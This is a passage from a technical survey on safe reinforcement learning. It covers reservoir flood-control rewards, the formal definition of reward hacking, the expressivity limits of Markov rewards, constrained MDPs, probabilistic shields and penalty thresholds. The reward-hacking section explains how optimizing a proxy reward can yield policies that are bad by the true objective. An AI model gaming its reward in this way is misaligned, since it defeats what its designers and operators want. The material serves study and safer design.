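Quinn and colleagues then tested all the policies on 100 times as many simulated flows. Several policies from the supposedly cautious first version let the 100-year flood over the dikes, though they generated electricity well by either version's measure. The second version yielded policies that still kept the 100-year flood below the dikes. These policies also had low damage according to the first version's penalty, but they produced less power.

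Quinn and colleagues attribute the failure to averaging, because dry years can mask a severe flood. Suppose one day of flooding has a penalty of 1,000,000, over 13 times the penalty at 11.25 metres. Over 20 years, that day adds as much to the average as seven days a year at 6.5 metres. A policy can therefore offset a disastrous day by avoiding many harmless ones.

Protection against large floods requires some of those harmless days of moderately high water. The second version's best policy for flood protection released water early in the monsoon season to make room in the reservoirs. As a result, the river in Hanoi rose above 6 metres more often but above 11.25 metres less often. The first version penalises these moderate levels, which probably discouraged early releases. One of the first version's compromise policies kept the large Hoa Binh reservoir high for power production and relied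 on the much smaller Thac Ba reservoir to absorb floods. In wet years, the large reservoirs filled up and spilled water towards Hanoi while the smaller ones still had space.

The steep penalty also made the results unreliable. A few extreme days dominated each average, so nearly all the policies scored worse on the larger set of simulations, and some that had looked poor ranked among the better ones. An algorithm that picks the best policy on 50 sequences may just be picking one that happened to miss the worst floods.

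The first version's penalty is a sum of daily amounts, so a designer could use it in an ordinary MDP. The second version's flood measure is not such a sum, because neither a yearly maximum nor a 1-in-100 level can be calculated by adding up daily amounts. Quinn and colleagues could use it because their search algorithm evaluated each policy by simulation, without solving a Bellman equation.

### The formal definition of reward hacking

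AI researchers use the term reward hacking when optimizing an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the standard that the designer really cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions for the same system. One is the true reward, which captures what people want, and the other is the proxy that the computer optimizes. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

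$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Suppose the true penalty for a failure of the two-setting plant is 200, but the designer sets it to 50. With a discount factor of 0.95, pushing is worth 25.2 under the designer's reward and 0 under the true one, while careful running is worth 20 under both. The two rewards rank the settings differently, so they are hackable. If the true penalty is 60, pushing is worth more than careful running under both rewards, and the designer's error does no harm. This remains true if the plant can also push with some fixed probability at each step, because both returns increase with that probability.

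Skalse and colleagues give another example, in which a robot cleans some or all of three rooms that the owner values equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable. If it leaves out the bedroom as well, they are hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Ignoring differences in value can cause the same problem. A proxy that treats the rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the third alone, although the third is worth more.

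Their main theorem is that such harmless simplifications are impossible on any set that contains a policy and all policies whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. The set of all stochastic policies is one example. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

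$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward defines the direction in which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small move from a policy's point raises one return and lowers the other. If the set of policies is rich enough, this move leads to another policy in the set, and the original and new policies form a hackable pair.

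So for the dam, leaving electricity out of the reward cannot be entirely harmless if the owners care about power. One policy might run the turbine steadily but occasionally let the water drift from its best level. Another might hold the level perfectly with the turbine off. The second policy has the higher return, but the owners may well prefer the first. Considering only high-return policies does not avoid the problem, because Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the optimum, however small.

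This result does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as those that fix one action for each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets, every reward has at least one unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the finite-set result fails for a plant whose only policies are always running carefully and always pushing. Any other reward ranks these two policies in the same order, reverses them or makes them equal. Even where an unhackable partner exists, the designer's reward may not be one.

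Some rankings of policies do not correspond to any reward. Skalse and colleagues examined a system with two states and two actions, which has four policies that fix one action for each state. These four policies can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but only 12 of these rankings result from some reward on states and actions.

The theorem shows only that a badly ranked pair exists, and Skalse and colleagues stress that this is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies that are excellent by the true reward but score badly on the proxy. A solver would never choose these, so the only harm is a missed opportunity.

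The size of the disagreement does not matter to the definition either. If the true penalty for a plant failure is 90 instead of 200, the designer's penalty of 50 still forms a hackable pair with it. But pushing is then worth 18.5 under the true reward, compared with 20 for careful running, a modest loss. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore differences below some threshold.

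They chose a strict definition because learning algorithms can stop at policies that nobody predicted. With an exact solver, the designer mainly needs to know whether the optimal policy is acceptable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a definition closer to this concern, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and calls the proxy hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. For a dam or a power plant, the obvious reference policy is how its operators already run it.

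An error in the model can reverse a ranking, just as an error in the reward can. With a penalty of 50 and a discount factor of 0.95, pushing is the better choice only if the true failure probability is below 1.45% per step. If the true probability is 2%, pushing is worth 14.5 and is the worse choice, so a designer who believes the probability is 1% will choose the wrong setting.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the main theorem to such errors. On any rich enough set of policies, two models that rank the policies differently must rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one model gives every policy the same return. The paper also proves a limit on how serious the reversal can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's probability for any event in the next step is wrong by at most 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns of two policies ranked in opposite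 orders cannot differ by more than about 0.1 in both models, out of a maximum return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 10 out of 100. The high discount factor that protected the two-setting plant therefore makes the choice of policy more sensitive to errors in the model.

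## Choosing between a penalty, a constraint and a separate safety rule

When an optimal policy breaks a safety limit, the designer can raise the penalty in the reward, give the solver the limit as a constraint, or work out which actions are safe and forbid the others before the solver starts. The right choice depends on the safety criterion, because a penalty works perfectly for some criteria but no penalty of any size works for others.

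### What a single reward can express

The return is a sum over steps, so a reward can handle criteria that are also sums, such as output, fuel use or repair bills. If the operators know how much each of these is worth relative to the others, the designer needs only a reward. Criteria that apply to the policy as a whole are harder to express this way.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some lists of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every policy on the list optimal and every other policy worse. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. The paper's smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state.

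Suppose, for instance, that a plant alternates between day and night shifts and has two pumps. To spread the wear, the operators want a different pump in each shift, and they don't mind which way round. The return of every policy is the sum of a day part $D$ and a night part $N$:

| Day | Night | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pump A | pump B | $D_A + N_B$ | yes |
| pump B | pump A | $D_B + N_A$ | yes |
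| pump A | pump A | $D_A + N_A$ | no |
| pump B | pump B | $D_B + N_B$ | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $D_A + D_B + N_A + N_B$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. The designer can fix this by recording in the state which pump ran last and rewarding each change of pump.

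In another example from Abel and colleagues, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the system never reaches, so no reward can separate the two. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) replies that such policies lead to the same outcomes, so there is no reason to prefer either. That seems right as long as the model is accurate, but the difference matters if the real plant can reach that state.

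Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a list of acceptable policies or proves that none exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, and uses a linear program to look for a reward that separates the two groups. They tested it on small random systems, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some lists had no suitable reward, and such lists became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also prove that two systems can each have a suitable reward for the same task even though no single reward works in both, so an operator with several slightly different plants can't assume that one reward will work for all of them.

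Few operators could write such a list, since 24 states and three actions already allow about 280 billion policies. They are more likely to have several objectives and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the way the rule does only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate returns. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes:

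- lexicographic objectives, which compare policies on the first return and use the second only to break ties;
- max-min objectives, which judge a policy by its lowest return;
- objectives that count how many returns reach their thresholds;
- objectives that require one return to reach a threshold and then maximize another.

If a water company can send 10 units to a northern town, 10 to a southern town, or 5 to each, a max-min objective favours the even split. A weighted sum never does, because one town gets everything if the weights differ, and all three options tie if the weights are equal.

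Markov rewards are similarly limited in expressing risk aversion. Someone who prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing might score each run by the square root of its return, since $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ is more than $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward produces these scores if the discount factor is at least 0.5. In that case, two rewards that rank all runs in the same order can differ only by a shift and a change of scale, and taking a square root is not such a change. The problem is again memory, because the value of the next unit depends on how much the run has already earned, which the state does not record. Adding a running total to the state fixes this, but it can greatly increase the number of states.

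These results concern the ranking of all policies, but some designers need only the optimal policy to be right. Suppose the two-setting plant also has an idle setting, which produces nothing and never fails, and the operators rank safety strictly above output. They would rather idle for ever than accept any chance of failure. No penalty gives this ranking because, whatever the penalty, a policy that runs carefully and pushes rarely enough has a return close to 20 at a discount factor of 0.95, while idling has a return of 0. Yet any penalty above 81 makes careful running optimal, which is the policy the operators would choose.

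Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because, in complex problems, the solver often returns a policy that isn't the best one. They note that if only the best policy has to be right, a suitable reward exists for any policy that fixes one action for each state. A reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for departing from it is enough, but this doesn't help a designer who is still looking for the policy. With a small model and an exact solver, getting the best policy right is usually sufficient. Problems can arise when the best policy does not fix one action for each state, which is often the case with limits on risk.

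### Constrained MDPs and the Lagrangian

A constrained MDP keeps a second tally beside the reward. Each step has a reward $R$ and a cost $C$, and the task is to

$$\text{maximize } E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \le d$$

Other versions use long-run averages or a finite horizon. Both tallies are weighted sums of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a linear program can find the best policy by solving for these frequencies.

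A second method uses the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective. With $J_R$ and $J_C$ for the two expected sums and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, it is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,[\,J_C(\pi) - d\,]$$

If $\lambda$ is fixed, $\lambda d$ is a constant, and maximizing $L$ is an ordinary MDP with the reward $R - \lambda C$. The multiplier is then a penalty for each unit of cost. With a constraint, however, the designer sets the limit $d$ and the algorithm searches for the multiplier. It repeatedly computes a policy, then raises $\lambda$ if the policy's cost is above the limit or lowers it if the cost is below.

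The racing car from the Berkeley notes shows why the best policy may need to randomise. Its mechanics wanted it to spend at most a tenth of its time warm. If the car drives slowly when warm and, when cool, drives fast with probability $q$, then in the long run it spends a share $q/(1+q)$ of its steps warm and earns an average of $(1+2q)/(1+q)$ per step. Two of these policies fix one action for each state. With $q=1$ the car earns 1.5 but is warm half the time, which breaks the limit, and with $q=0$ it is never warm but earns only 1. Randomising with $q=1/9$ keeps the car warm exactly a tenth of the time and earns 1.1, more than the fixed policy that meets the limit.

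A penalty can't produce $q = 1/9$ either. If the penalty for each warm step is below 1, the car earns most by always driving fast when cool, and if it is above 1, by never doing so. At exactly 1, every value of $q$ earns the same. The policies that fix one action for each state are the corners of the region of visit frequencies that the car can reach, and a single reward always has an optimum at a corner. The limit cuts off part of this region, and the best remaining point lies on the cut, between two corners.

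Operators who don't want a controller that chooses actions at random can often use a deterministic one that remembers past steps. For example, a car that drives fast on every ninth cool step also spends a tenth of its time warm, on average, but it has to count its cool steps.

### A penalty at which every policy ties

Massiani and colleagues use a very small system to show what this means for safety. It starts in a safe state, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1. If it leaves, it fails one step later and incurs a penalty $p$. The discount factor is 0.1, so the return from leaving is $1 - 0.1p$.

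The operators accept some risk but discount it, so a failure one step from now counts as 0.1, and they set the limit at 0.01. If the system chooses only once, it may leave with a probability of up to 0.1. Leaving with probability 0.1 is the best policy within that limit, since leaving is the only way to earn any reward.

The optimal policy always leaves if the penalty is below 10 and never leaves if it is above 10. At a penalty of 10, leaving and staying are both worth 0. The best permitted policy is then optimal, but a solver could also return a policy that always leaves, with ten times the permitted risk, or one that never leaves and earns nothing, because these are optimal too.

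Constrained MDPs have a property called strong duality. Massiani and colleagues point out that it guarantees only that, for some penalty, at least one optimal policy of the penalized problem also solves the constrained one. Other optimal policies for the same penalty may be unsafe or wasteful, so choosing the right penalty doesn't guarantee a solution. This problem doesn't arise when the permitted risk is zero, because the best policy then no longer has to balance between two actions. They prove that a large enough finite penalty always works in that case.

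### A 5% limit for the two-setting plant

The two-setting plant, whose operators allow at most a 5% chance of failure within 100 steps, has the same problem. At a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal policy always pushes if the penalty is below 81 and never pushes if it is above 81. At 81, every policy has a return of exactly 20, so no penalty makes occasional pushing the only optimal policy.

Replacing the penalty with a constraint is not enough if the constraint discounts the risk. Suppose the designer uses the 5% as the limit on the *discounted* risk of failure. The plant can then push in about 26% of steps, chosen at random, because failures far in the future add little to the discounted risk. Its actual chance of failing within 100 steps would be about 23%.

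The criterion has a deadline, so the model needs a clock. The designer adds the number of remaining steps to the state, drops the discount factor and works backwards from the end. If $V_k$ is the best expected total with $k$ steps left, then $V_0 = 0$ and

$$V_k = \max\{\,1 + V_{k-1},\;\; 2 - 0.01p + 0.99\,V_{k-1}\,\}$$

The first option is careful running and the second is pushing. Pushing is better exactly when $V_{k-1} < 100 - p$. If the plant fails, it loses its remaining output and incurs the penalty, so pushing is better only near the end, when little output is left to lose.

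With $p = 95$, the plant should push as long as the value of the remaining steps is below 5. The values for one to five remaining steps are 1.05, 2.09, 3.12, 4.14 and 5.15. The plant therefore runs carefully for 95 steps and pushes in exactly the last five. Other penalties give the following results:

| Penalty | Steps in which the plant pushes | Chance of failure | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
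| 50 | last 41 | 33.8% | 126.5 |
| 90 | last 10 | 9.6% | 109.1 |
| 94 | last 6 | 5.9% | 105.7 |
| 95 | last 5 | 4.9% | 104.8 |
| 97 | last 3 | 3.0% | 102.9 |
| 101 | none | 0 | 100 |

A penalty can meet the limit once the model includes the clock, but there is little room for error. Any penalty between about 94.9 and 95.9 gives five pushes. A designer would be unlikely to guess this range from the 5% limit, and rounding 95 down to 90 would nearly double the chance of failure.

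A policy without randomness can push at most five times, which leaves a little of the 5% unused. A randomising policy can use the remainder by also pushing in the sixth-last step with a probability of about 10%. This raises the expected output only from 104.80 to 104.90, which is hardly worth the trouble. Having a clock matters much more. Without one, a plant that uses the same odds at every step does best by pushing with a probability of 5.1%, which gives an expected output of 102.5.

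The clock makes the model 100 times larger, with 2,400 states instead of 24. It also produces behaviour that concentrates all the risk at the end of the period, which some operators will find odd. If the plant keeps running after step 100, the operators probably care about its state at that point, and the criterion should include that.

### Forbidding unsafe actions before optimizing

If the operators accept no risk, the designer can leave safety out of the reward. Value iteration can run on the viable states, using only the safe actions that the viability algorithm has listed, and maximize output without a penalty. Massiani and colleagues describe the zero-risk problem this way, as an ordinary MDP inside the viable region. For example, the braking car with perfect brakes cannot choose to accelerate at distance 8 and speed 2. The designer can change the reward without affecting safety, as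 long as the model of the brakes is right.

Removing dangerous actions before optimizing the policy and overriding them afterwards both keep the car safe. With overriding, however, the policy is optimized for a car that can take those actions, so its other choices may work badly for a car that can't.

A list of allowed actions is too crude when some risk is acceptable. Each push has a 1% chance of failure, so a rule that permits a 1% risk per step lets the plant push forever, and any stricter limit stops it from pushing at all. The rule needs to account for how much of the total permitted risk the plant has already used.

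*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that keeps this account. A shield blocks unsafe actions whatever the reward is, and reinforcement learning means learning a policy by trial and error. The method first computes, for each state, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Ordinary value iteration approaches this probability from below, so stopping early would underestimate the danger. The method therefore uses variants of value iteration that give a guaranteed upper bound.

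The method then adds a risk budget to the state. At each step, the policy chooses an action, or a random mix of actions, together with a new budget for every state that might come next. The shield accepts the choice only if

- the average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no more than the current budget, and
- no state receives a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it.

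An unsafe state always needs a budget of 1. Suppose the two-setting plant, with its clock, starts with a budget of 5%. Running carefully leaves the budget unchanged. A push uses 0.01 for the possible failure, and if the plant survives, its budget becomes $(0.05 - 0.01)/0.99 \approx 4.04\%$. Further pushes reduce it to 3.07%, 2.09%, 1.10% and 0.10%. Making a sixth push with certainty would need 1%, so the shield allows it only with a probability of about 10%. The solver, which now maximises output alone, schedules the pushes at the end. This gives the best randomised policy from the previous calculation without the designer having to search for a penalty.

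Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under the shield, every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and budget keeps the risk within the limit. This holds even for poor policies, so it also holds while a learner is still experimenting. They also prove that if the minimum risks are known exactly, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that respect the limit. If upper bounds are used instead, its return approaches the optimum as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

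The guarantees require a finite model whose safety-relevant part the designer knows exactly, though the rest can be unknown. In a version of Pacman, for example, the shield needed a model of where the player and the ghost could move but not of the coins, which left a little over 100,000 states. The other tests used a data buffer and four grid worlds, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training in every test. It also earned more than two standard algorithms for constrained problems, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty as it learns. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good return in every test. The shielded learner was slower than one without a safety constraint, especially where the shortest route was too dangerous. The shield used the correct safety model in every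 test, so the results don't measure how it would perform with a wrong one.

### Requirements that something must happen

Some requirements concern what the system must eventually do. A robot may have to reach a charger, or a plant may have to return to its inspection state again and again. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements, with operators for "always" and "eventually". An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so it expresses degrees poorly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one policy ranking that LTL can produce and Markov rewards can't, and another that Markov rewards can produce and LTL can't. If neither the system nor the policy involves chance, an LTL formula can only sort policies into two groups, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst.

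The obvious combination is to demand that the formula hold with certainty and maximize a reward among the policies that satisfy it. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, show that this can leave the designer without an optimal policy. (The ω-regular constraints in the title are a class that includes everything LTL can express.)

Suppose a plant earns 1 per step at a discount factor of 0.95 and must eventually shut down for good. Shutting down after $n$ steps earns $20\,(1 - 0.95^n)$. Never shutting down earns the full 20 but breaks the requirement. No permitted policy is optimal, because shutting down one step later always earns a little more.

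A policy can still come as close to the best possible return as the designer likes. To come within 1 unit of 20, the plant has to run for 59 steps before it shuts down. Zeitler and colleagues prove the general result in a similar way, by following the highest-return policy for a fixed number of steps and then switching to one that is certain to satisfy the formula. Because of discounting, a late enough switch loses almost no return. They also show how to compute such policies in polynomial time.

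Operators probably do not want a policy that postpones a mandatory shutdown for as long as discounting makes the delay worthwhile. They usually have a deadline, and including it in the requirement solves the problem. "Shut down within 1,000 steps" is a safety requirement for a model with a clock, because a plant still running at step 1,001 has entered a forbidden state. Zeitler and colleagues report from earlier work by Miller and others that if any policy can meet a requirement of this type, there is an optimal policy that fixes one action for each state.

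### The argument over constraints and penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They write about deep learning, but their three objections also apply to controllers.

The first is that the penalized problem may not have the right solution for any penalty. In their example, the task is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where $\sin x = \epsilon$. But with a penalty weight $c$, the minimum of $\cos x + c \sin x$ is always at one end of the range. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it is at 0, which is safer than necessary. The two-setting plant without a clock also jumps between extremes as the penalty changes.

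The objection applies only partly to MDPs. If policies can randomise, strong duality ensures that some penalty makes the right policy optimal, but wrong policies are also optimal under that penalty. If the designer allows only deterministic policies, or uses a neural network that can represent only some policies, there may be no penalty that makes the right policy optimal, as in the cosine example.

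Ramirez and colleagues' second objection is that penalties are slow to tune. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The smaller penalties left the average at 54% or less, the larger ones raised it to 75% or more, and none came within a point of the target. The Lagrangian method replaces the penalty with a step size, which controls how fast the multiplier changes, and 15 of the same 20 values hit the target. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest penalty. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. In deep learning, though, every attempt is a full training run, and one of their examples took seven runs to find an acceptable penalty.

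This objection is much weaker when the designer can solve the model exactly. A computer can work through the plant's 100 steps in a moment, so bisection finds the range around 95 almost immediately.

Their last objection is about accountability. A reviewer can check a stated limit, and relaxing it visibly changes the specification, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. In the plant example, lowering the penalty from 95 to 90 raises the chance of failure from just under the limit to nearly twice the limit. But this problem comes from treating the penalty as the specification. A designer can instead write the 5% limit into the specification, use a penalty to find a policy, and then compute the policy's failure rate.

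Constraints also have difficulties. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian methods can oscillate or diverge, and on their cosine example the basic version does not converge until they add damping. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data, though penalties are no better. Ramirez and colleagues also observe that a multiplier that keeps growing often means the constraint is impossible to satisfy, which is useful for control engineers to know.

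The strongest theoretical argument for penalties is the zero-risk case, in which a large enough penalty produces the best safe policy and the designer can use any ordinary solver. Massiani and colleagues also cite practical evidence from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning. They say penalty methods found useful policies that satisfied the constraints there, and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems, such as CPO. This evidence may not support *fixed* penalties, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite the same Safety Gym study as the source of PPO-Lagrangian, whose penalty changes during training until the limit holds. If that is the method Massiani and colleagues mean, the result favours one way of solving constrained problems over another, and Ramirez and colleagues could cite it too.

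The two camps therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would accept a penalty for something the operators only want less of, and Massiani and colleagues say that penalties alone are ill-suited to limits that permit some risk. Both approaches can apply when the requirement is never to fail. A penalty is then convenient if the designer doesn't know the viable region. If the designer does know it, forbidding unsafe actions is more robust, because a later change to the reward can't undo the prohibition.

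### Which form for which criterion

The choice between a penalty, a constraint and a separate safety rule depends first on whether the operators have a threshold in mind or only a preference, and then largely on how the safety criterion adds up over time.

| Criterion | Suitable form | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A cost with a known price, such as fuel or repairs | Term in the reward | An accurate price can still give an unacceptable failure rate |
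| Something to reduce, with no threshold | Penalty | The operators have to judge the resulting behaviour |
| Never enter the failure set | Forbid unsafe actions, then optimize; or a large enough penalty | The viable region must not be empty |
| Risk over a fixed period at most $\delta$ | Constraint or probabilistic shield, with a clock in the state | Discounting the risk weakens the limit; the best policy may randomise |
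| Risk at each step at most $\delta$ | One constraint for each step, with a clock in the state | The risk over the whole run can be much higher |
| Long-run average at most $d$ | Constrained MDP with averages | The best policy may randomise or keep count |
| Tail measure of a run's total cost | Running total in the state, and a constraint on the expected excess over a level $\eta$ | The designer also has to search for $\eta$; the model grows quickly |
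| One objective strictly before another | Optimize the first, then the second among the policies that remain | A tiny gain in the first outweighs any loss in the second |
| Best result for the worst-served party | Constrained MDP that maximizes a floor under every return | The best policy may randomise |
| Something must eventually happen | Deadline, with a clock in the state | Without a deadline there may be no optimal policy |

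## Setting the size and place of a penalty

If the requirement is never to fail, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe. The required size depends mainly on how long the system can keep earning rewards after the decision that makes failure inevitable.

Suppose a plant earns 1 per step while it stays within its limits. If it leaves them, it earns 2 per step for $T$ steps and then fails for certain, which incurs a penalty $p$ and ends the run. Staying is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and leaving is worth

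$$\frac{2(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T p$$

Staying is therefore the better choice if

$$p > \frac{\gamma^{-T}-2}{1-\gamma}$$

| Steps until failure | Penalty needed at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Penalty needed at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | none |
| 20 | 62 | none |
| 50 | 1,920 | none |
| 100 | 376,000 | 73 |

A penalty of 1,000 can fail to keep a plant within its limits even when leaving them gains only 1 per step. With a delay of 50 steps before failure and a discount factor of 0.9, discounting shrinks the penalty to about 5, while the higher output is worth about 10 more than staying, so the optimal policy leaves the limits. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of up to 68 steps, the optimal policy stays within the limits even without a penalty, because failure ends all later output and that loss outweighs the gain.

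### The threshold theorem

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty threshold exists for every deterministic system with bounded rewards and a bounded time to failure. Above this threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state and achieves the highest return possible without failing. They call the resulting value function a safe value function. Raising the penalty further changes nothing in the viable region, because no optimal run that starts there incurs it.

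The proof compares a step that leaves the viable region with a step that stays inside it. Leaving is never optimal if the best reward for leaving, plus the discounted value of the best lost state, is less than the worst reward for staying plus the discounted value of the worst viable state. Solving this condition for the penalty gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_{\text{lost}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

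- $T_f$ is the time to failure, counted from the first lost state. In the plant above it is $T-1$, because the first of the $T$ steps starts inside the limits.
- $R_{\text{lost}}$ is the highest reward for one step in a lost state. The term that contains it is the most the system can earn after leaving.
- $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for any step that does not end in the viable region, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for any step that does.
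- $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any viable state, given that the system must stay viable.
- The factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ makes up for the discounting of a penalty that arrives $T_f$ steps late.

For the plant at a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives thresholds of 10.7, 64 and 1,922 for delays of 10, 20 and 50 steps. Each is 2 above the true threshold because the formula allows for a reward of 2 in the failure state. If the failure state has no reward, the designer can replace $T_f+1$ with $T_f$ to get the exact threshold.

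The formula is usually less precise than this. Suppose the braking car has perfect brakes and receives a reward equal to its speed at every step, including the one on which it crashes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives a threshold of 18.7, but solving the model shows that any penalty above 3.6 is enough. The formula's threshold is higher because it assumes that the car can go directly from the worst viable state (standing still right next to the obstacle) to the best lost state (a long run at full speed), which is impossible.

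The formula still shows which rewards raise the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When they rewarded it only for resting at its target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being close to the right altitude at any speed, the satellite needed a penalty of 111, because some lost states now earned rewards. When they instead gave negative rewards for high speeds and for using the thruster, it needed 136, because some viable states now earned negative rewards. Positive rewards in viable states and negative rewards in lost states never raise the threshold.

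A higher discount factor usually lowers the threshold, but not always. In another example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds from the ledge. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 per second during a one-second fall. The penalty must exceed 59 when the discounting has a time constant (the time in which a reward loses 63% of its weight) of 0.2 seconds. The threshold falls to 4.3 at 2 seconds but rises to 5.4 at 10 seconds, because the controller then gives more weight to the reward lost while crossing the shelf.

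### Where the assumptions break

In a finite deterministic model, the time to failure from a lost state always has a bound, because a run cannot visit the same lost state twice. If it could, it could repeat the loop forever without failing, and the state would not be lost.

Penalties are harder to set in continuous models, because the time between leaving the viable region and failing can have no upper bound. Suppose a deviation doubles at each step, the controller can then correct it by at most 1, and the system fails when the deviation reaches 2. The controller can hold any deviation up to 1, so these deviations make up the viable region. If the deviation is slightly above 1, the excess doubles at each step even with full correction. An excess of a thousandth takes 10 steps to cause a failure, and an excess of a millionth takes 20. If rewards are higher outside the viable region, no single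 penalty deters every small departure. Putting the system on a grid restores a bound on the time to failure, but a finer grid raises both the bound and the required penalty.

Massiani and colleagues reply that models of this kind are least accurate at this boundary. A common model of two-legged walking predicts states from which a robot would take infinitely many steps to fall. But in numerical studies of that model and similar ones, a robot that could avoid falling could always stop within two steps. Massiani and colleagues say this matches practice with real robots.

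The theorem covers only zero-risk requirements and assumes an exact solution. If a neural network approximates the value function, changing the values of lost states can also change the values of viable ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case.

### Bounds that need less information

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use only the range of the rewards and the time to failure, which they write as $H^*$. They charge a cost $C$ at every step after a failure, forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, their condition is

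$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The exponent in the published condition appears to be one too small. In the assumption, $H^*$ is the number of steps from the first lost state, but the proof uses it as the number from the state before, where the controller takes the unsafe action. For the plant with a delay of 10 steps, the published condition requires a single penalty above 5.8, so a penalty of 7 would satisfy it without keeping the plant safe. Using $H^*+1$ gives the exact threshold, 8.7. The error is harmless if the designer overestimates the time to failure by at least one step.

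Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, do not need the time to failure either. Their system switches between an untrusted controller and a safe backup. If no reward is negative and the model has $n$ states, they set the penalty to

$$p = \frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}$$

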